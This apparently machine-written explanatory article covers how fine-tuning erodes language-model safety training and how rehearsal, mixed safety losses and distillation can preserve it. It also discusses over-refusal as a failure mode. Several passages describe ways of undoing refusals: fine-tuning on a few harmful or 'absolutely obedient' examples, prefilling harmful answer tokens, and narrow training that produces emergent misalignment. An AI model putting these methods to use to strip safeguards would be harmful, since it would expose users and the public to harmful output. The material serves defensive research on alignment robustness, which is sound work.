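# Mixing safety and alignment data into continued fine-tuning

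## How later fine-tuning wears away safety training

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, help with legitimate ones and act on a set of intended values. This trained tendency is the model's safety alignment. It can weaken when someone trains the model again for another purpose, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. This loss, called erosion, can happen even if the new data contains nothing harmful. One remedy, rehearsal, mixes examples of the wanted behaviour into each later round of training.

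The erosion of safety training is usually understood as a case of catastrophic forgetting, a long-known problem with neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on a new task can move them to values that no longer work for an old one. How much a network forgets depends on the tasks and their order.

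### Where refusals come from, and why people retrain

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. At this stage it will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's weights to make prepared answers to prompts more likely, and some of those answers are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without reinforcement learning.

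A later update is often supervised fine-tuning again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the aligned model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), $u_i$ is the user's message, $a_i$ is the desired answer and $m$ is the number of examples. Each term covers one answer in the new dataset and shrinks as that answer becomes more probable. If the dataset holds only conversation summaries, the sum is the same whether or not the updated model still refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour.

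Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the thin side of $B$ and $A$ is 16 wide, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

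Companies retrain models mostly for commercial reasons. They want outputs in their own format, a model that knows their subject matter, or a small model that does one job as well as an expensive large one. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, reports that hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of those two models, for trillions of tokens in total. OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email saying that existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Demand is growing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Whoever retrains an open-weight model decides whether to include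 safety data in the training mixture.

### Two measures

Most studies of erosion report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. For a set $H$ of such requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge rates the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

The judge is normally another language model. A test request might be "Write a text message from a fake bank that gets people to send me their password." Despite the name, the researcher can just send the request without trying to attack the model.

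Over-refusal is the refusal of legitimate requests, and researchers usually measure it on harmless prompts that look dangerous. One example is "How do I shoot a bride and groom in a dark church without a flash?", a photography question that a model might refuse because of the word "shoot".

A bad model can score well on either ASR or over-refusal alone. The over-refusal rate is zero for any model that answers everything. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark and be useless. The problem is acute for rehearsal, because training on many refusals is an obvious way to lower ASR while raising over-refusal.

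### Erosion from harmless data

Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that harmless data can erode safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5, so it is a strict form of ASR.

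One pass through Alpaca raised that rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. (The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories. Higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

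Those models are long out of date, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on somewhat newer ones and found larger increases. After full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand gave poor protection, and even a perfect score before fine-tuning was a poor guide to the score afterwards. A Llama model trained on 256 additional safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%, ending worse than the version without them. With 10,000 additional examples, it ended at 59.6%.

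The training recipe also damaged the model's general ability, though. The same 100 examples cut the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Few customers would ship such a model. The LoRA results are closer to practice. With 100 examples, ASR was 2.4%, lower than before training, but with 5,000 it reached 44.8% while MMLU stayed at 65.3%. A customer who checked only that model's general ability would miss the safety problem.

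*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026) examines how far such figures depend on the set-up. The researchers object that earlier experiments used arbitrary training settings, whereas a real developer tunes until the model does its job. They trained four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, tried several settings, kept the most accurate version of each model, and gave it 1,840 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that the automatic judge Llama Guard flagged as harmful.

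| Model | Before | Maths word problems | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most changes are small, and several are improvements. The two alarming figures, for the Qwen models after multiple-choice training, are largely an artefact. Those models had learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and Llama Guard often rated that letter unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking that answers are coherent before trusting any safety score.

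The results also depended on the benchmark. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one and less safe on another. Harmfulness tended to rise in the first pass or two through the data and fall later, so a study that stops early finds more erosion. The researchers used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, and left out the 250 safe prompts that resemble them. The figures therefore can't show whether a drop in harmful answers came with a rise in over-refusal.

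Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Still, every model and dataset pair they tested got substantially worse than its starting point. Harmless fine-tuning can clearly erode safety, but a difference of a few percentage points between two single runs is weak evidence of any effect, including that of a remedy. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether the effect persists in frontier models.

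### Why refusals go first

Shared weights explain why some forgetting occurs, but not why refusals can collapse within a handful of training steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to refusals' dependence on the first few tokens of an answer. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 work, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers compared the chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, along harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens.

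Much of the effect of safety training lies in the model's choice of opening words, so later training can weaken it by changing that choice alone. Two experiments illustrate this. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained chat model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

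Harmless data can accidentally disturb safety training. Chat models tend to open ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a summarisation dataset start directly with the summary. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that this mismatch produces unusually large updates at the positions where refusals begin. The timing is consistent with their hypothesis. On SAMSum, a dataset of conversation summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 training steps and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

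If the early steps do the damage, making them gentler should prevent much of it. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, known as warm-up, cut the final ASR on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8% with no loss of summary quality. Researchers who test rehearsal without warm-up may therefore credit the safety data with a gain that warm-up alone would have produced. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma-1.1-7B on SAMSum barely raised its ASR (from 1.8% to 2.0%), but the researchers used a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the result may reflect the training settings more than the model.

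The content of the answers matters too. Fraser and colleagues kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the datasets' answers with ones from the model they were about to train. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. This would be expected if erosion comes from pulling the model towards unfamiliar text, whether at the start of an answer or later.

There is less agreement on whether a few examples in the harmless data that resemble harmful ones cause most of the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless examples, selected because their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful ones, raised ASR above 70%, compared with 13% for a random 100. Guo and colleagues instead picked the examples that resembled harmful ones least, and ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random set. Selection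 affects the severity of the damage, but no set of 100 examples was safe under Guo and colleagues' aggressive training.

They also found signs that the damage can be repaired. Inside the fine-tuned model, a signal favouring refusal still built up from layer to layer, but a stronger one favouring compliance overtook it. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. After a 100-example update, retraining on 10 safety examples brought ASR to zero. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

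### Harmless, harmful and narrowly bad data

Explicitly harmful examples wear away safety training faster and further than the harmless data discussed so far. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, at a cost of under $0.20, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 pairs and to 80.0% with 100. Adding safety examples to the mixture reduced the damage but did not undo it. Warm-up, which worked well on summaries, did not help with harmful data. In the 2024 experiments, the attack success rate was 88.9% without it and 89.4% with it. Harmful examples train the model to produce the behaviour that safety training suppressed, so fitting them well conflicts with staying safe.

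In principle a developer can screen such data out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can catch explicitly harmful examples, but harmless examples that erode safety training usually pass. Some examples are also hard to place in either group. Qi and colleagues wrote 10 conversations with no toxic content, in which the model declared itself an absolutely obedient agent and carried out innocent instructions. After fine-tuning on these conversations for 10 epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. None of the moderation tools they tried had flagged any of the examples.

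Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned far outside programming. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes and builds on this case. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the misalignment appears in answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views, and training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations can also cause it. Training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to produce the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven, and some test questions bring it out far more than others.

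It is debatable whether emergent misalignment is a form of erosion. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as narrow training wearing down the internal structures that alignment had built. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* points out that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests, which a simple loss of refusals does not easily explain. Such a model can therefore have a low ASR and a low over-refusal rate and still give alarming answers when asked what it would do with power. Detecting this requires open-ended questions about values and conduct.

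## From rehearsal in continual learning to a mixed training loss

Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the update, whereas Guo and colleagues used them to repair a model afterward. The method comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones.

Anthony Robins set out two versions of rehearsal in 1995. In plain rehearsal, the developer keeps some examples of the old task and trains on them alongside the new data. In pseudorehearsal, used when the old examples are gone, the developer feeds random inputs to the network before the update, records its outputs, and mixes these input-output pairs with the new data. Training on the pairs keeps the network close to its old behaviour, and the developer doesn't need to know what the old task was. Frean and Robins (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks*,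 wrote that pseudorehearsal worked well in practice for nonlinear networks, although nobody had yet analysed it.

### Storing old examples

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, applied rehearsal to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their method, CLEAR, saves past experience in a replay buffer for later training. For each step, the buffer holds what the agent saw, what it did, the reward it got, its estimate of future reward and the score it gave each possible action.

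Training then uses equal parts new and replayed experience. The usual reinforcement-learning losses apply to both, with a correction because the replayed actions came from an older version of the agent. The replayed half also carries two penalties, which grow as the network's action probabilities and reward estimates drift from the stored ones. (Dark experience replay likewise matches stored output scores, while gradient projection uses old examples to restrict the direction of each update.)

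The researchers trained one network on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, cycling through them repeatedly. On a puzzle with keys and doors, the average reward over all of training was 10.9 without replay and 18.1 with CLEAR. A separate network trained only on the puzzle averaged 19.9. Replay without the two penalties averaged 16.6, so most of the benefit came from replay itself.

The proportions of new and replayed experience mattered little within a broad range. The puzzle score was 17.9 with 75% new experience, but it fell to 13.4 when the network trained on replayed experience alone. A small buffer also worked nearly as well as a large one. Over 900 million frames of play, the network scored 18.07 with a buffer of 5 million frames and 18.13 with one of 450 million. It did show some forgetting with the small buffer, and Rolnick and colleagues suggest it may have overfitted to the few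 examples it kept seeing.

### Generating old examples

Sometimes past data can't be stored, for example because privacy rules forbid it. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee et al., 2017) replaced the buffer with a generator, a second network that learns to imitate the inputs of past tasks. Rehearsal on examples produced by a model is called generative replay.

When a new task arrives, the old generator produces inputs that imitate those from earlier tasks, and the old solver (the main network) labels them. A new solver trains on a mixture of these labeled pairs and the real data from the new task. A new generator trains on the inputs from the same mixture, so that it can imitate both the old tasks and the latest one when the next task arrives.

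In one test, the solver learned to recognise handwritten digits over five rounds, with two new digits in each. Without replay it completely forgot the earlier digits, but with generative replay it did almost as well as with real stored images. The researchers also tried replaying random noise with the old solver's labels, which is close to Robins's original pseudorehearsal, and it did not help. Noise had been enough in earlier work on very simple binary patterns, but the solver's response to noise apparently contains too little information about how it classifies images. The same is probably true of language models. A random string of tokens doesn't resemble anything a user would send, so a model's response to it contains little information about when the model refuses.

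The method depends on the quality of its generator. Shin and colleagues saw some loss of performance when they repeated the two-digits-at-a-time test on photographs of house numbers, which are harder to imitate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that, with both stored and generated data, protection against forgetting depends on how much of the earlier learning the replayed experience preserves.

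A language model already generates text, so it can imitate its own old training data. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used this ability in *LAMOL*, with the smallest version of GPT-2. They wrote every example as a context, a question and an answer, and trained the model on each one both to produce the answer from the context and question, and to produce all three parts from only a start marker.

Before each new task, the model generated imitation examples from the start marker, equal in number to a fraction γ of the size of the new dataset. The researchers threw out the malformed ones (at most 1%) and mixed the rest with the new data.

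Sun and colleagues tested LAMOL on a sequence of five tasks, including question answering, database queries and sentiment analysis. Average scores at the end were 51.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 74.3 for LAMOL with γ = 0.2 and 76.6 for a model trained on all five tasks at once. Real data scored higher than the same amount of generated data in both the original and reverse task orders, by 1.3 points or more when the data amounted to 20% of the new task. They also report that real examples are much more efficient, since 5% real data beat 20% generated data. But that margin was only 0.2 points (74.5 against 74.3), and with the tasks in reverse order the generated data won, 76.9 to 75.9.

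Two problems with LAMOL are relevant to repeated safety updates. First, using a single start marker dilutes earlier tasks. With γ = 0.01, the first task makes up about 1% of the data during the second task and only about 0.01% during the third, because the model generating the examples was trained on a mixture that hardly contained the first task. Giving each task its own start marker lets the developer divide the generated examples equally among earlier tasks. Second, the model sometimes generated examples that didn't match the marker. When prompted for a reading-comprehension example, it once generated a passage about a television cast, followed by a question about whether "this review" was negative or positive.

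### A small share of old data

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, returned to training on stored examples, this time with much larger models. They started from the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, a model trained to follow instructions on 50 datasets. They taught it eight new tasks in sequence, such as writing haikus, simplifying text and imitating a celebrity's tweets. While training on each task, they mixed in 1% of the data from every earlier task.

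After all eight tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model kept 99.8% of the performance it could reach by training directly on each task, and the smaller model kept 98.0%. In shorter tests with one new task at a time, replaying 0.25% of the old data worked almost as well as replaying 1%, while without replay the model forgot catastrophically. The amount of replay did not visibly affect how well the model learned the new task.

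The 1% is a share of each old dataset, not of the training mixture. Each old dataset counted as 100,000 examples, so 1% of 50 datasets is 50,000 examples. The new task adds 100,000 examples, so old data makes up a third of the mixture. Even at the 0.25% setting, there are 12,500 old examples, or 11% of the mixture. The paper gives good evidence that a small part of each old dataset is enough, but it did not test a mixture with only 1% old data.

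The researchers also measured accuracy on 12 datasets that were in neither the original training nor the replay. It fell only slightly over the eight tasks, from 48.2% to 46.6% for the smaller model and from 65.6% to 64.4% for the larger. Replaying some instruction-following tasks therefore protected others. This is encouraging for safety because developers can't rehearse every situation. However, the 12 datasets were all conventional language tests with short, checkable answers.

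For comparison, Scialom and colleagues adapted LAMOL to the 3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the same 12 datasets dropped to 33.6%. They suggest that LAMOL is badly suited to tasks with long written answers. They also investigated why T0 resists forgetting, and concluded that pretraining matters more than size. A much smaller pretrained model also kept most of its performance, while a randomly initialised network of 3 billion parameters could not learn the tasks well.

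### When the old task is safety

In all of these experiments, the researchers had a test set for every task, and usually a score from joint training to serve as an upper limit. Safety has no such test set, since a benchmark samples only a few kinds of harmful request, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the same update can improve the score on one benchmark and worsen it on another. Researchers therefore can't say that a model has kept 98% of its safety, as Scialom and colleagues could say of its ability to write haikus. A 2% loss, trivial for haikus, might be serious if it meant that a widely used model answered one more harmful request in every 50.

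Safety also applies to almost every input. A model can tell from the input whether to classify sentiment or write a database query, because one task uses film reviews and the other uses database questions. But a user might ask for a query that lists every patient with HIV along with their home address, and the model then has to apply its old safety training within the new task. It also has to keep helping with the many sensitive requests that are legitimate, so training has to preserve the old answers as well as the refusals.

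Finally, the original data is often secret. Developers who download an open-weight model usually don't get the examples that taught it to refuse, so they must use a public safety dataset or generate one, and the model then rehearses data that only resembles the original. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) and *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) both describe ways to synthesise replacements for unavailable training data.

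### The mixed loss

Rehearsal changes the fine-tuning objective by adding one term. Let $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the new task's examples and $L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$ the average loss on the safety examples, for a model with weights $\theta$. Let the mixing ratio $r$ be the share of the whole training mixture that is safety data. If training draws examples at random from the mixture, it minimises on average

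$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{safety}}(\theta).$$

Dividing by $1-r$ leaves the best $\theta$ unchanged and gives the more common form:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{safety}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the safety loss relative to the task loss. When every example has equal weight, $\lambda$ is the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples.

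Suppose a developer adds 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples. The safety data is 10% of the size of the task data, so $\lambda = 0.1$, but its share of the whole mixture is $r = 500/5{,}500$, or 9.1%. The gap between the two figures widens as more safety data is added. When the safety and task datasets are the same size, $\lambda$ is 100% and $r$ is 50%.

Papers use the same letters for different quantities. In Shin and colleagues' loss, $r$ is the share of new data, the reverse of its meaning here. Scialom and colleagues use $r$ for the fraction taken from each old dataset. In LAMOL, $\lambda$ weights the loss for learning to generate examples, and γ corresponds to the $\lambda$ in the formula above. The table converts the amounts to one scale.

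| Set-up | Amount as stated | r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and colleagues, main experiments | Half new, half replayed | 50% | 1 |
| Scialom and colleagues, first new task | 1% of each of 50 old datasets | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | γ = 0.2 | 16.7% | 0.2 |
| Scialom and colleagues, less replay | 0.25% of each of 50 old datasets | 11.1% | 0.125 |
| Constructed example | 500 beside 5,000 | 9.1% | 0.1 |

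(The values for Scialom and colleagues assume a new task of 100,000 examples.)

A developer can raise $\lambda$ without collecting more safety data by multiplying the safety loss or repeating the examples. Repeating each of the 500 examples 10 times gives $\lambda = 1$. The average loss then matches that of 5,000 distinct safety examples only if the 500 represent the larger set well. Otherwise the model may memorise them, a risk that Rolnick and colleagues raised about their smallest buffer.

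Counting examples can also overstate how much safety text the model trains on, because refusals tend to be short. If the 500 safety answers average 20 tokens and the 5,000 task answers average 200, the safety answers make up 10,000 of the 1,010,000 answer tokens, or about 1%. Two studies with the same $r$ can therefore use very different numbers of safety tokens.

If the safety data contains only refusals, neither term in the formula rises when the model starts refusing harmless requests unrelated to the task. The task loss penalizes refusals only on the task's own prompts. To protect against over-refusal directly, the safety data has to include legitimate requests with helpful answers.

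### Incidental and inherent conflict

Why might a small amount of replay be enough in one case and far too little in another? A constructed example with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows one reason. The model starts at $u = 0$, $v = 0$, where it is perfectly safe but has not learned the task. The losses are

$$L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u+v-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

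The task loss is zero whenever $u$ and $v$ add up to 1, while the safety loss is zero only when $v = 0$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of the task loss is $u+v-1$ for both parameters, so they rise together from $(0, 0)$ and stop at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The task loss is now zero, but the safety loss has risen from 0 to 0.125. The solution $(1, 0)$ would have avoided this damage, but gradient descent changed $v$ because doing so was part of the shortest route to a solution.

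With a share $r$ of replay, training stops only where both of these slopes are zero:

$$(1-r)(u+v-1) = 0, \qquad (1-r)(u+v-1) + rv = 0.$$

The first equation requires $u+v = 1$. Substituting this into the second gives $rv = 0$, so $v = 0$ and $u = 1$. Any replay share strictly between 0 and 100% leads to the same point, $(1, 0)$, where both losses are zero. This kind of conflict is incidental, meaning that a solution satisfying both objectives exists but training on the task alone misses it.

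The share still determines how long the model takes to get there. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1% replay, $v$ climbs to about 0.49 in under 30 steps, almost as if there were no replay, then halves roughly every 1,400 steps. With 10% replay, it peaks at about 0.44 and halves roughly every 140 steps. A developer who stopped after 100 steps would see almost no effect from 1% replay, although with enough training it would have prevented all the damage.

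Now suppose that the task data itself requires $v = 1$, so the task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$. The slope of the mixed loss is zero when

$$(1-r)(v-1) + rv = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad v = 1-r.$$

With 10% replay, $v$ ends at 0.9, and training longer doesn't lower it. Reaching 0.5 takes 50% replay. No setting satisfies both objectives, and the mixing ratio only determines how the loss is split between them.

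Rolnick and colleagues similarly distinguished forgetting from interference. A person who doesn't drive for years may forget how, while a person learning to drive on the left and on the right at the same time faces interference, because the habits conflict. To find out which problem they had, the researchers trained one network on their three tasks together. It did about as well as separate networks, so the tasks were compatible and the drop in performance during sequential training was due to forgetting.

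The erosion caused by fine-tuning on conversation summaries looks mostly incidental. Explicitly harmful examples inherently conflict with safety data, which would explain why adding safety data only partly offset their damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Many real datasets probably cause both kinds of erosion. For example, a pharmacology company might train a model to answer questions about lethal doses that a public safety dataset teaches it to refuse. Replaying more of that dataset would make the model worse at its job, so it would be better to change the safety examples.

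The two-parameter model is much simpler than a real network, which has limited capacity, especially when LoRA restricts how its weights can change, and may have no exact equivalent of the point $(1, 0)$. A real network's loss also isn't a simple bowl, so training can settle in different places depending on the data order and learning rate.

### A bound on the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derived bounds on how much training on the mixed loss can degrade a model. They start with a developer who wants the lowest task loss that keeps the loss on some available safety data below a set limit. Turning that limit into a penalty gives the formula with $\lambda$. The available data is a proxy for the original safety data, which may be secret.

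Their first theorem bounds the safety gap, which is how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the original safety answers than an ideal model would. Up to constant factors, the gap is at most the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so doubling the weight on safety halves it. The second depends on how far the proxy's prompts differ from the original prompts, and the third on how far the answers differ. Increasing $\lambda$ does not reduce the last two. A developer who keeps adding data from a poorly matched safety dataset will therefore eventually see little further improvement in the bound.

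The second theorem limits how much the safety data can reduce task performance. The capability gap (the same measure, applied to the task answers) is at most $\lambda$ times the disagreement between the safety answers and the task answers on prompts that occur in both datasets, with more weight on prompts that are common in the safety data. If the datasets share no prompts, or give the same answers wherever they overlap, the limit is zero and the safety data does not reduce task performance. Disagreement on shared prompts is inherent conflict, as with the pharmacology company's questions about lethal doses.

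These results need strong assumptions. The probabilities the model assigns to answers must stay within bounds, so that no single answer can produce an unlimited loss. The model must be able to reproduce the original safety answers, the proxy answers and the task answers exactly. The proof of the second theorem also assumes that a single model can answer task prompts as the task data does and every other prompt as the safety data does. Training must find the exact minimum of the mixed loss, whereas real fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data. The theorems also treat each dataset as a complete distribution of prompts and answers, so they don't show whether 100 safety examples are enough or 10,000 are needed.

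Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama-2-7B, but their "safety" data contained no refusals. They used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. They trained the base model on Orca, then fine-tuned it on other data with a proxy for Orca mixed in. Two of the proxies had the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older OpenAI model wrote those in the other. The proxy with GPT-4 answers preserved the original behaviour better at every positive value of $\lambda$ they tried, and Orca itself did best. This supports the prediction that closely matched answers matter, at least for general instruction-following.

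They also varied the new task while rehearsing Orca, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9 (an $r$ of 9% to 47%). Replay interfered least with learning to edit code and more with learning Alpaca's general instructions, which resemble Orca's. In the theorem, only identical prompts can conflict, but this experiment suggests that broadly similar kinds of prompt can too. That is plausible for a neural network but goes beyond the proof.

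The main alternative to rehearsal in their analysis is to keep the weights close to their starting values, which requires no safety data. In their experiments this preserved the original behaviour well but limited learning of the new task more than the mixed loss did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar drawback with SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA that modifies the weight changes to preserve safety. It made both of their Llama models safer but consistently less accurate. On one science dataset it left Qwen-3-8B less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA did.

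## Training on stored answers versus matching the original model's outputs

A developer who mixes safety examples into fine-tuning must choose what the model should learn from them, as well as how much weight they get in the loss. The developer can train the model to produce the answer stored with each example, or to keep the output scores it had before the update. Experiments on small open models show that these two targets can lead to very different behaviour, even though they look almost interchangeable because a safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests.

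### What the model learns from a stored example

Supervised replay treats a safety example like any other training example. If the replay buffer $B$ holds prompts $x$ with stored answers $y$, the safety loss is the average

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\left[-\log p(y \mid x;\ \theta)\right].$$

Logit distillation uses more of the model's output. At each position in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the update, the developer runs the original model (the teacher) over each prompt and stored answer and saves its logits, $z$. Training then penalises the squared distance between $z$ and the current model's logits, $h_\theta(x,y)$:

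$$L_{\text{dist}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)\sim B}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x,y) - z \rVert^2\right].$$

A single formula covers both targets and their combination:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{dist}}(\theta).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is supervised replay. With $\beta = 0$ it is dark experience replay (DER), and with both weights above zero it is DER++. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER and DER++ for image classifiers. Both methods match logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. They save the logits partway through training, so some are poor, and DER++ adds the correct labels to compensate. In safety work the teacher is normally a finished, fixed model.

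The extra information in stored outputs helps most when the buffer is small. In one test, a network learned to recognize ten kinds of object, two at a time. With 200 stored images, its final accuracy was 44.8% with ordinary replay, 61.9% with DER and 64.9% with DER++. With 5,120 images, the figures were 82.5%, 83.8% and 85.2%.

The two losses affect the model differently from the first training step. Suppose a stored refusal begins with "I", and the model gives that token a probability of 60%. The slope of the supervised loss with respect to the token's logit is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so training raises the logit until the probability is close to 100%. The distillation loss starts at zero because the model is still identical to its teacher. It has no effect until the task data moves the probability away from 60%, and then it pulls the probability back to 60%.

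Distillation also requires more computing resources. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so storing the logits for 500 answers of 100 tokens each means saving about 6.4 billion numbers, or about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A developer can instead run the original model alongside the one in training, which takes extra memory and computation.

### Using safety examples as a constraint

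Safety examples can also limit an update without serving as training targets. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, proposed a method that compares two gradients at every step. (A gradient lists the slope of a loss for every weight.) Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on a random batch of stored examples. If $g^\top g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, a step that helps the task would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

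$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

Otherwise it uses $g$ unchanged. A-GEM imposes one constraint on the average across old tasks, which makes it much faster than GEM, an earlier method that imposed a separate constraint for each old task.

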